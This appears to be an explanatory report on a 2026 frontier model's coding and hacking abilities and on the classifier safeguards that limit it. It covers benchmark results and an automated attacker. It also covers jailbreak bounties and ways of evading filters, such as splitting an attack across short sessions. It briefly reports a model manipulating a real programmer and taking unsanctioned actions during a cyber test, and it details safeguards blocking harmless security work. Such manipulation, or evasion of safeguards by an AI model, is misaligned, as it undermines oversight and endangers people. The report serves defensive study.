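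According to the newsletter criticalinsights, Fable 5 won at medium effort for about the same cost as Opus 4.8 or less, and Opus 4.8 did slightly worse on the hardest tasks when given more effort. Developers might therefore do better to try Fable 5 at medium effort before paying for the highest setting of a cheaper model.

Cognition, the company behind the benchmark, later revised it to give a score of zero to runs in which the model looked up sources containing the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. It is unclear whether such lookups raised any of the June scores.

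FrontierCode tests quality more than endurance. FrontierSWE, another benchmark in the system card, has only 17 tasks, including building a database server and speeding up a compiler, but allows 20 hours for each. Fable 5 ranked first with an average of 2.12, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 3.26 and GPT-5.5 at 3.94. These figures appear to be average ranks, so lower is better. They support the claim that Fable 5 leads on long jobs, but cannot show that its lead grows as jobs get longer.

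### What developers found, and what they check by hand

Willison (2026) used the model for more than five hours on launch day. In *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*, he called it slow and expensive, but had trouble finding tasks it could not do. Two days later, he wrote in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (2026) that it knows many tricks and will use almost any of them to reach its goal. That is useful when it is hunting for a bug, but makes a loosely worded goal riskier.

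Several companies described longer sessions in customer stories published by Anthropic, though such stories favor customers who were pleased. In Anthropic's *How Cognition trusts Claude Fable 5 to work through the night*, Cognition's Silas Alberti says earlier agents stayed on a task for a few minutes or perhaps an hour before they drifted. Alberti helped create FrontierCode, yet he says of benchmarks that "we trust no eval", and Cognition has its best programmers use each new model for a day of real work. In Anthropic's *How Cursor knew Claude Fable 5 was ready for the hardest 1%*, a developer named Schmidt says he no longer had to keep repeating his goals to the model.

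An engineer at the finance company Ramp gave a more mixed report in Anthropic's *Q&A*. He asked Fable 5 to remove all the circular dependencies from a large Python codebase. It made a lot of progress and Ramp kept much of the code, but he described the job as a test of where the model fails.

Mitchell Hashimoto, a well-known software developer, found Fable 5 best at hard, focused tasks with a clear measure of success. Gergely Orosz quotes him in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* and draws a similar lesson from Sumner's project. Orosz thinks that a team trying to repeat it needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and the willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well the attempt will work. Few projects have all three, so the speed of the Bun translation is probably a poor guide to ordinary programming.

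The checks that developers still make themselves are mostly to see whether the tests and reviewing agents work. Before merging, Sumner confirmed that the tests were running and that none had been skipped. He could not read a million lines, so he compared samples of the old and new code side by side and looked at whether the reviewing agents were catching real differences. Anthropic's migration guide also recommends running the tests on deliberately broken code to make sure that they fail.

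How much code a person needs to read depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Ramp's chief technology officer recommends keeping changes small enough for people to review properly in code that handles logins, access to data or the movement of money. He accepts large changes where tests can show whether the code works. In *Practical Loop Engineering*, Osmani (2026) says he runs five to ten agents at a time and hands a task over completely only when he has a very clear idea of its stopping conditions and constraints. He reviews the code from other tasks more closely.

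## Hacking ability of the underlying model

A model that can read a large codebase, run commands and keep trying for hours can use the same skills to break into software. Anthropic said at launch that, without safeguards, people could use the model's cybersecurity abilities to cause serious damage. Fable 5's filters pass nearly all hacking tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic measured these abilities on Mythos 5 with every safeguard off.

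### From a flaw to a working attack

Suppose a browser sets aside memory for ten numbers, and a malicious web page gets it to write an eleventh. The extra number overwrites other data, and the browser crashes. An attacker who can cause this crash on demand has found a flaw and built a proof of concept, but cannot yet read the user's files or run programs on the computer.

To take control, the attacker has to choose which data the browser overwrites and what replaces it. Modern software makes this harder, for example by placing data at random addresses, so the attacker usually needs a way to read memory as well as write to it. Security researchers call such abilities primitives. An attacker who combines enough of them to make the browser run code of their choosing has a working exploit. Browsers also run web pages in a sandbox, a closed-off process with few permissions, so a complete attack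 often needs a second exploit to escape it.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested the two steps separately in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, which Anthropic published the day before the launch. The study covers Mythos Preview but not Mythos 5. They gave each model 21 recent patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Comparing the versions before and after a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Opus 4.8 crashed the unpatched system through 15 of the flaws and Mythos Preview through 18. Mythos Preview also used eight of the flaws to take full control of the machine, while Opus 4.8 did so with none.

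Mythos Preview's 18 crashes cost about $2,200 in API credits, and its eight full exploits cost $15,700. The first crash took 31 minutes, but Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports this as the time the model needed to write an exploit, which makes the result sound more dangerous than it was.

Attackers can use the time a patch takes to reach users. The 18 Firefox fixes in the same study were public in Mozilla's source code for a median of 19 days before the update came out. Mythos Preview wrote its first working Firefox exploit in just under an hour. Mozilla had recently moved its small updates from a monthly schedule to a roughly weekly one, which shortens the wait but still gives attackers days to work.

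### Tests of Mythos 5 without safeguards

In the system card, Anthropic reports results on four hacking benchmarks, which cover different stages from finding a flaw to exploiting it. CyberGym mostly tests the ability to find flaws. The model gets a general description of a known flaw in an open-source program and has to trigger it. The benchmark has 1,507 tasks, and the model gets one attempt at each.

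In Anthropic's own OSS-Fuzz test, the model has to find a flaw in fully patched open-source software, without a description of the flaw, and exploit it as far as it can. The test covers about 830 entry points into 228 projects. A crash scores 0.2, the ability to write to memory scores 0.4, and control over which instructions the program runs next scores the full 1.0. Anthropic chose entry points with known crashing inputs, so the success rates may be higher than they would be for software in general.

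ExploitBench, by Lee and Brumley, tests models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and can earn up to 16 flags for progress from a first crash to running arbitrary code. V8's defenses stay on. The grading software replays each exploit with memory arranged in different ways, so a model cannot succeed by reusing an address that worked once.

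Anthropic ran ExploitBench with and without automatic prompts to keep going when the model stopped early. Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 flags with the prompts and 10.44 without them, so the prompts made little difference. Even without them, Mythos 5 reached full code execution on more than half of the flaws. GPT-5.5 averaged 4.44 flags.

Anthropic built the Firefox 147 test with Mozilla. The model receives crashes in 50 categories that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in the browser's JavaScript engine. It must work out which crashes are useful, then write an exploit that reads a secret and copies it to another directory, which ordinary JavaScript cannot do. Anthropic ran five trials for each category, and Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 221 of the 250 trials.

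| Test | Measure | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Triggered the described flaw | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Caused a memory crash or better | 80.0% | 76.7% | 61.5% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Could write to memory or better | 32.4% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| ExploitBench | Average flags out of 16 | 10.75 | 9.90 | 5.56 |
| Firefox 147 | Produced a working exploit | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |

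The gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 widens as the task gets closer to a finished attack. Mythos 5 scored only 7% higher than Opus 4.8 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger flaws that have already been described, but ten times as high at writing Firefox exploits. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 often gained control of a value in one of the processor's registers but then failed to turn that into running code. Mythos 5 was also better at finding flaws. On OSS-Fuzz, where the model gets no hints about the flaw, its lead in causing crashes was larger than on CyberGym.

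Mythos 5 was only slightly ahead of Mythos Preview on every test except Firefox, much as Anthropic had told Glasswing members to expect. It rarely progressed from an unknown flaw to full control. On OSS-Fuzz it earned the top score on 13 targets, fewer than 2% of the total and one more than Mythos Preview.

*The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, criticized the Firefox test after Anthropic used it for Mythos Preview. The post objected that the test used only the JavaScript engine, without the browser's sandbox, that an older model had found the flaws, and that Mozilla had already patched them. These objections are correct and also apply to the June test. The 88.4% figure therefore does not estimate the chance of breaking into an up-to-date Firefox. The comparison with Opus 4.8 still holds, because both models worked from the same crashes and ran in the same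 software.

Claude Opus 5 repeated the pattern in late July. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but was well behind at turning them into exploits. The restricted Mythos 5.1 then met or exceeded Mythos 5's results across Anthropic's own cyber tests, according to its system card.

### The UK's simulated networks

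An attack on an organization takes more than one exploit, because the intruder has to move from machine to machine, collect passwords and reach something valuable. UK AISI tests whether models can do this using cyber ranges, which are small simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. It tested early versions of Mythos 5 on three ranges, and Anthropic published AISI's conclusions in the system card.

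| Range | What it simulates | Mythos 5 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A company network with weak security | Solved in 6 of 10 attempts | Mythos Preview did equally well |
| Doing Life | A similar network with some basic defenses | Not solved; reached step 21 of 23 | No model had solved it |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Not solved; 2 of 7 industrial milestones | Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts |

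Doing Life adds antivirus software on every machine, turns off outdated protocols and requires signed network traffic. These ordinary precautions kept Mythos 5 from finishing, though it reached step 21 more consistently than any other model. UK AISI concluded that Mythos 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it has access to them, but drew no strong conclusion about industrial systems.

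Real networks would be harder to attack. Nobody defended the ranges during the tests, and nothing responded when the software recorded signs of an intrusion. The model also started with a foothold and an objective, so it did not have to break in or choose a target.

The tests may also understate the model's hacking ability. UK AISI expected a larger token allowance to improve the results. It had tested early versions of Mythos 5, and with Mythos Preview it found that a newer version did better than the first one it received.

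Such tests go out of date quickly. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that AI cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

Testing the model without filters also risked unsanctioned actions. UK AISI ran seven models on two ranges in late July and found 19 such actions in ten of the 122 attempts. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Mythos 5 tried to manipulate a real programmer during the exercise. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity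 tests.

### Why Anthropic chose the lower risk tier

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has two tiers of cyber risk. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with attacks that use known techniques, but large operations still depend on people. A Tier 2 model carries out whole operations by itself, developing new attack methods and adapting to stay inside the victim's systems.

Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1. Its discussion of the tiers gives no score that would have put the model in Tier 2, so outsiders cannot easily check the decision. UK AISI's results are consistent with it, because Mythos 5 started from a foothold the testers provided and did not finish the range with basic defenses. The OSS-Fuzz results are harder to reconcile with Tier 1, since the model found flaws in fully patched programs and used a few of them to gain full control without hints. Anthropic appears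 to require that a model carry out a whole operation, including persisting against defenders, before moving it to a higher tier.

A Tier 1 model can still be very dangerous if a person chooses the target and gets the model inside. Anthropic seems to have accepted this, since it wrote that the test results were strong enough to warrant filters against offensive use even though the model was in the lower tier.

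### How security professionals reacted

Many security professionals worried more about the speed of familiar attacks than about new kinds of attack. On 12 June, *Security Experts Discuss the Claude Fable 5 Launch* (Alger, 2026) collected several responses. Shane Barney, the security chief at Keeper Security, told companies to assume that attackers will exploit published flaws within hours rather than weeks, and advised them to automate updates for internet-facing systems. Margaret Cunningham of Darktrace was most concerned about the burden on defenders, who have to work out whether a flaw matters in their own systems and whether patching it will break something else.

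Devin Maguire of Cycode made a similar point in SecurityBrief UK's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 sparks cybersecurity warnings* (2026). He cited Verizon's annual report on data breaches, in which exploited vulnerabilities had become the most common way for attackers to get in, at 31% of breaches. The median time to patch was 43 days. Barney, Cunningham and Maguire all work for companies that sell security products, so they have a commercial reason to stress the danger. But the problem Verizon measured existed before Fable 5 came out.

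Other specialists doubted that the public model would be much use for security work. Sam Weeks of Prevalent AI told SecurityBrief UK that Fable 5's safeguards might keep people from using its abilities to find or fix flaws, but that it was too early to be sure. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM X-Force, complained that the model refused "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", according to PoweredByAI's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026).

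Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, thought the US government's fear was overdone. On 14 June he and other security leaders published an open letter asking the government to lift the export controls that had taken both models offline two days earlier. Katie Moussouris, Chris Wysopal and Paul Vixie were among the first to sign (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). By 16 June the letter had nearly 150 signatures (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

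Stamos told Axios that the White House was alarmed by Fable 5's ability to write proofs of concept, which defenders also need in order to understand a flaw. He said that only the restricted Mythos models could turn those proofs into fully autonomous attacks. The signatories added that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's smaller models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could produce the same kind of proof.

Anthropic's benchmarks support part of this argument, since Opus 4.8 came close to Mythos 5 at triggering known flaws. They include no results for Kimi. The limit Stamos described depends entirely on Fable 5's filters.

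Senator Mark Warner said that General Joshua Rudd, who leads the National Security Agency (NSA), had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The Economist printed the remark on 14 June, and a week later people on social media were claiming that the model had hacked the NSA. According to Tom's Hardware, the journalist who first reported the remark then explained that it referred to an authorized test in which Mythos worked alongside other tools.

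A US official later gave the Associated Press a more limited account, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026). The official said the model found flaws within hours, but did not say it exploited them that quickly. The two accounts differ on exploitation, the step at which Mythos-class models stand out, so the story is weak evidence of what the model can do against real defenses.

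### Cryptocurrency firms and developers

Cryptocurrency developers had particular reason to worry. In decentralized finance (DeFi), people lend and trade through smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold users' money. Anyone can usually read these contracts' code, and victims can rarely reverse a theft.

Omer Demirel, chief executive of Floors Finance, predicted "doomsday for the internet", according to Protos' *Anthropic’s public Claude Fable release has crypto on edge*. Billy Luedtke, who runs Intuition, expected a dangerous period followed by much better security. An analyst called The DeFi Investor advised people to spread their money over several wallets, use only heavily audited apps and revoke their token approvals, the standing permissions that let an app move their funds.

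Michael Egorov, the founder of Curve Finance, was more skeptical. He told people not to assume that a model good at finding browser bugs would be equally good at finding bugs in smart contracts. He expected attackers to steal the keys that control funds, or tamper with the outside code that DeFi websites rely on. The Milk Road, a newsletter, also rated a serious hack unlikely. Yellow's *Is Claude Fable 5 Crypto's Next Big Security Nightmare?* reports the newsletter's view that websites, key servers and the bridges between blockchains were easier targets than contracts that large teams audit constantly.

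Anthropic's tests cannot settle this disagreement, because they mostly involve memory errors in ordinary programs, while a smart contract is more likely to fail through a mistake in its logic or arithmetic. BeInCrypto's *Claude Fable 5* reports that an Anthropic model less capable than Mythos recently found a critical flaw in Zcash, a privacy-focused cryptocurrency, within 24 hours, after experts had missed it for four years. ZippFeed identifies the model as Opus 4.8, Fable 5's fallback. Blocking Fable 5 therefore still leaves the service with a model that can find serious flaws, though Opus 4.8 is much worse at exploiting them.

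The industry was already under strain before the launch. In April, Bloomberg's *A $285 Million Crypto Hack and Falling Rates Rock DeFi World* (2026) reported a theft blamed on hackers backed by North Korea. In late May, Manuel Aráoz of the security company OpenZeppelin said AI agents had made all DeFi unsafe, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Agents Render All DeFi Protocols Unsafe, Warns Security Expert* (2026).

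Mitchell Amador, who runs the bug bounty company Immunefi, warned of a "vulnerability apocalypse". ThreatCluster (2026) linked his warning to more than $634 million of DeFi thefts in April, before Fable 5's release.

### Recorded and unfixed flaws by late 2026

As security teams had feared, the number of reported software vulnerabilities rose sharply in 2026. It passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share known to have been exploited stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled too.

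It is not possible to tell from these counts how much any one model contributed, because the increase involved tools from several companies. Fable 5 was also offline for almost three weeks and blocked most security work when it was available. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), researchers who had used OpenAI and Google models reported two critical flaws in October in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites. The NSA's *News & Highlights* page lists a 21 October advisory recommending critical patches for PHP.

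Anthropic's models are finding flaws faster than maintainers are fixing them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of these flaws, and VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4% of the flaws counted were marked as fixed. Maintainers may have fixed some others that the ledger does not yet show as fixed, but the backlog is large enough to support Cunningham's and Maguire's concern about the work that follows discovery.

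## How classifiers send requests to a weaker model

Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so without safeguards it could write the same exploits. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests and reviews past traffic for signs of misuse. It also relies heavily on a filter that can stop an answer while the model is writing it.

Suppose a developer pastes in the login code of an online shop and asks Fable 5 to find any security hole and write an exploit that proves it is real. The steps below follow Anthropic's descriptions of the filter.

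### One request through the filter

As Fable 5 processes each token, it computes a large set of intermediate numbers called activations. The first stage of the filter is a probe that reads these numbers on all traffic and estimates whether the exchange is suspicious. Anthropic modeled the design on an earlier filter against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe in detail. Their probe computes

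p = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations at one token, w is a list of weights learned in training, and b is a constant. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the sums over neighboring tokens before applying σ, so that one odd word would not be enough to flag a whole exchange.

The probe adds almost no computation because the model has to produce the activations anyway. If the probe doesn't flag a request, Fable 5 answers as usual. The request about the login code mentions security holes and exploits, so the probe would probably flag it.

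When the probe flags an exchange, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a language model trained for this one job. In the earlier system, this classifier checked the request first and then the answer, in batches of tokens as the model wrote them. It read the two together because an answer can look harmless on its own. The filter for Fable 5 combines the second classifier's result with the probe's to decide whether to block. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the two kinds of detector pick up different things, so they work better together than either does alone.

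The first stage can raise many false alarms because each one only leads to a second check. Cunningham and colleagues report that in one version of the earlier system, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The final version refused only 0.05% of harmless queries during a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and added about 1% to computing costs when applied to Claude Opus 4. Cybersecurity is harder to filter because programmers deal with passwords, permissions and crashes all the time, whereas few people ask about nerve agents in their daily work.

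### The rules and the training data

Anthropic trained its earlier classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow and block. One rule allowed help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published the four categories it trains the cybersecurity classifiers to tell apart.

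| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, exporting stolen data, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
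| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, responding to incidents | Allow |

Penetration testing means breaking into a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weak points. Without permission, the same work is a crime, and a classifier cannot verify permission from the text of a conversation. Anthropic therefore blocks this work for everyone on Fable 5 until it has better ways to restrict access to people it knows are legitimate.

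For the training data, Anthropic collected harmful cybersecurity exchanges and added variations that resembled the jailbreaks it was most worried about. Its internal automated testers then generated attacks, which Anthropic added in repeated rounds. It gave more weight to long agent tasks because it thinks these are what make widespread abuse possible. An agent that works for hours can help an attacker more than a single answer can, because it can do much of the attack itself.

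### What the user gets after a block

The developer asked for an exploit, so the filter should block the request. What happens next depends on how the developer reached the model.

| Where the request came from | Result of a block at launch |
|---|---|
| Web, desktop and mobile apps | Opus 4.8 answers, and a notice tells the user which model did so |
| API, default settings | The API returns a refusal that states a category, such as "cyber" |
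| API, with fallback switched on | Another model answers, and the response records the change |
| Some other Claude interfaces | The latest Opus model answers, and the user cannot change this |

Developers who use the API have to plan for refusals. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, explains that a refusal arrives as a normal response instead of an error, so a program that doesn't check for refusals might treat an empty or half-finished answer as complete. A refusal can come before the first word or partway through the answer, and Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial text. Developers can let Anthropic choose the fallback model or list up to three models for the API to try in order.

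After a conversation in the API falls back to the weaker model, later requests in it usually go straight to that model for about an hour. This avoids paying for attempts that the filter would probably block again, but it also means that one mistaken flag early in a long job can send the next hour's work to the weaker model.

Opus 4.8 is still useful for security work, since writing exploits is the main task where it falls well short of Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 helps no more than Opus 4.8 with cybersecurity tasks, which is true only as long as the classifiers work. Opus 4.8 has its own, weaker cybersecurity safeguards, so it might also refuse to write the exploit. Anthropic advised professionals who needed such work to apply to its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the safeguards on Opus for approved users.

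### Why Anthropic chose a wide safety margin

As a safety margin, Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests to Fable 5 that are probably harmless, including much of the low-risk category and some benign work.

The margin was wide partly because Anthropic wanted to release the model sooner. In the system card, the company says it put robustness and coverage first for this reason and left improvements in precision for later. Anthropic also says it moved staff from other teams in the month before the launch to double the number of people working on the problem. A more accurate classifier would have needed a smaller margin, but developing it would have delayed the release. In effect, much of the inconvenience of launching earlier fell on users with harmless security questions.

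The margin also provides some protection against jailbreaks. An attacker may find a wording that makes a request look slightly safer than it is. If the filter blocks only clearly dangerous requests, that wording may be enough to get an exploit through. With a wide margin, it would more likely unlock something harmless near the edge, such as a routine check for known flaws, and the attacker would have to disguise the exploit much better.

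### An illustrative base-rate calculation

Even an accurate filter mostly stops harmless people if attackers are rare. Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 sessions are harmful, and the filter catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 4% of the rest. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Anthropic.

| Sessions | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 39,996 | 959,904 | 999,900 |
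| All | 40,095 | 959,905 | 1,000,000 |

About 40,100 sessions fall back to the weaker model, and 99 of them, or roughly one in 400, are harmful. Catching every attack would add only one more harmful session, which would barely change that ratio. Cutting the rate of wrong flags from 4% to 0.4% would raise it to about one in 41.

Whether stopping one harmful session justifies 400 needless fallbacks depends on how much harm that session would have done. If it would have produced working ransomware, the fallbacks seem justified, at least where the 400 others still get a decent answer from Opus 4.8. But one in 400 is an average over everything the filter flags. Requests at the outer edge of the margin are less likely than average to be harmful, so the case for blocking them is weaker.

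At launch, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The example's 4% is consistent with that, although Anthropic's figure also includes the biology, chemistry and distillation filters, so the share for cybersecurity alone must be lower. We can't tell from the published figure how many of the flagged sessions were harmful. If 10,000 of the million sessions were harmful instead of 100, the same filter would still flag only 4.95% of all sessions, and one flagged session in five would be harmful. Attackers are probably not that common among ordinary customers, but the published rate is compatible with it.

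### A flag after 27 turns

Anthropic reports in the system card that Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs (99.3%) on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The prompts openly ask for an exploit, so the result doesn't show how often a disguised attack would succeed.

The flag came after 27 turns on average, out of a maximum of 300. A turn in this test is one exchange between the model and the test software, which is much less than a turn in Claude Code. The delay is a little surprising, since the model is asked to write an exploit from the start. It is probably because the first steps resemble ordinary debugging, in which the model reads a patch, compiles a program and runs it. 10a Labs, a company Anthropic engaged to attack the safeguards, found that the classifiers reacted to the broader pattern of an operation once enough pieces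 had appeared together.

The user has the full-strength model until a classifier raises a flag. Anthropic said in its launch post that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on its cybersecurity evaluations when a block ended the answer instead of passing it to Opus 4.8. If that was also true of the ExploitBench runs, the early turns were mostly preparation. Preparation can still help an attacker, who could take the model's notes on a flaw and continue with another tool. The average also doesn't show how late the latest flags came, and the three runs without a flag matter more if the model got far in them.

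An attacker might also split the work into short sessions that each show too little of the pattern to detect. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread across many requests, but this search can find them only after the model has answered.

Repeated checks also cause trouble for honest programmers, because a long session gives the filter more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of a wrong flag, independent of the others. A session of five steps then has a 0.5% chance of at least one wrong flag, and a session of 100 steps has a 9.5% chance. This may partly explain why the filters triggered in 20.9% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench attempts, compared with an average of below 5% for ordinary sessions. People who use the model for long coding jobs will probably be interrupted more often than average.

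### Complaints about harmless requests

Security specialists ran into the filter as soon as the model came out. According to The Context (2026), Matt Suiche of the AI security startup Tolmo told TechCrunch that when he asked Fable to "write secure code", it treated the request as cybersecurity work and downgraded him. He thought the trigger seemed to be based on keywords. Anthropic's description of the filter and 10a Labs' findings both suggest something more complicated, but a classifier trained on hacking conversations could easily learn to give too much weight to words that are common in them.

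Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that the service also sent his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. Secure coding and incident response are both on the list of benign uses that Anthropic published in July, so the filter should have let this work through under the company's own rules.

In the system card's test of harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% through the API with its classifiers on. This doesn't show that the classifiers rarely intervene, because Anthropic ran the test with model switching active, and a prompt that Opus 4.8 answered presumably did not count as a refusal. The test also used single questions in 16 policy areas, not long programming sessions.

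Anthropic acknowledged at launch that harmless requests would sometimes trigger the classifiers and frustrate some users, and it promised to reduce false positives as quickly as it could. But the classifier it added after the June suspension flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, as Anthropic admitted when it announced the model's return.

By September the interventions had also lost Anthropic some goodwill among customers. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Perla has a commercial interest in customers wanting alternatives.

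Anthropic's billing rules are more neutral evidence of how often the classifiers block requests wrongly. Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, but only in categories where it measures few false positives. As of September, cybersecurity was not one of these categories, apparently because Anthropic still thought wrong blocks were too common there to charge for them.

### What changed in Fable 5.1

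Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, kept the two-stage filter but changed some of the rules. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session on average than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. The announcement also describes the change as 60% fewer false positives. These are different measures, but they would be almost equal if harmful sessions are as rare as in the base-rate example. In that example, cutting wrong flags by 60% would reduce fallbacks from about 40,100 to 16,100, and about one in 160 flagged sessions would be harmful.

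The improvement came partly from letting Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, so it would now help the developer with the login code find the vulnerability. Requests for penetration testing or writing exploits still go to an Opus model.

The classifiers also still block searches for flaws in compiled programs. Anthropic thinks attackers use this technique more often than defenders, because defenders usually have the source code for their software and attackers often do not. The rule will inconvenience some defenders, such as a company that wants to check a product it bought without the source code.

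Anthropic had given part of the reasoning in July, when it argued that defenders gain more than attackers from learning about a flaw, and that Fable should be free to find and fix flaws that many available models can find. But the company still wanted then to block searches for flaws that no other widely available model could find. The rule for Fable 5.1 is simpler and more permissive because it allows searches of source code in general.

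Test results from September support treating finding flaws differently from exploiting them. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 caused at least a crash in 78.7% of OSS-Fuzz trials and Claude Opus 5 in 79.4%. Opus 5 was already on general sale and allowed to search source code, so blocking Fable 5.1 from doing so would have withheld very little from attackers. Mythos 5.1 was much better than Opus 5 at writing exploits, producing a working Firefox exploit in 98.0% of trials, compared with 52.4%. The new rule still carries some risk because a user can find a flaw with Fable 5.1 and write the exploit by other means.

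Anthropic also tried to reduce mistaken blocks of purely defensive work, such as fixing known flaws and responding to incidents. To measure this, it sampled cybersecurity traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the entirely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's did, and it still caught the harmful examples in a separate test. Fable 5.1's filter blocked more defensive work than Opus 5's because Fable 5.1 was better at writing exploits, so Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for it.

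## Attempts to break the cybersecurity safeguards

Fable 5's filter caught almost every openly worded request for an exploit in Anthropic's tests, but a real attacker would try to disguise the request. At launch, Anthropic addressed this concern by citing a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for the faults they find. It said that over 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, but the testers were attacking Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5. Other testers attacked Fable 5's own safeguards, and UK AISI got partway through them within days.

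### What Anthropic expected of the filter

A jailbreak for one task might let an attacker exploit a particular flaw in Firefox, but it might not work on the next target. Anthropic worries more about universal jailbreaks, which allow harm on a larger scale because the attacker does not have to find a new jailbreak for each task.

Anthropic expected the filter to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and said it would quickly update its defenses if a universal jailbreak became public. Several days is not long for a criminal group that could make money from a jailbreak. The protection therefore depends on both the filter and how quickly Anthropic notices a successful attack.

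To test the filter, Anthropic wrote a set of hacking tasks that included exploiting vulnerabilities, creating ransomware and taking over a target system. It chose tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would suggest the safeguards had worked, not that the model lacked the skill. The results therefore don't directly show how much of the newer model's greater hacking ability an attacker could use. Harder operations usually take longer and give the classifiers more to detect, so it may also be harder to get them past the safeguards.

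### The tests before launch

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks for single tasks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of simple tasks |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then parts of longer tasks |
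| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | Five days on one attack, about five on another | A Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Probably Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No success at creating ransomware |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not published | No task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single questions |

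None of these testers had found a universal jailbreak for long agent tasks by launch.

Anthropic ran both bounties with the security company Gray Swan. Participants worked in Claude Code and could use other tools, including other AI models, as long as the model under test did all the key intellectual work. Both successes in the public bounty involved simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses. The private bounty was so difficult that Anthropic began paying its participants by the hour to keep them interested.

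The automated attacker is a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and it can start again when the safeguards block it. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, each with its normal safeguards. It got Fable 5 to complete 5%.

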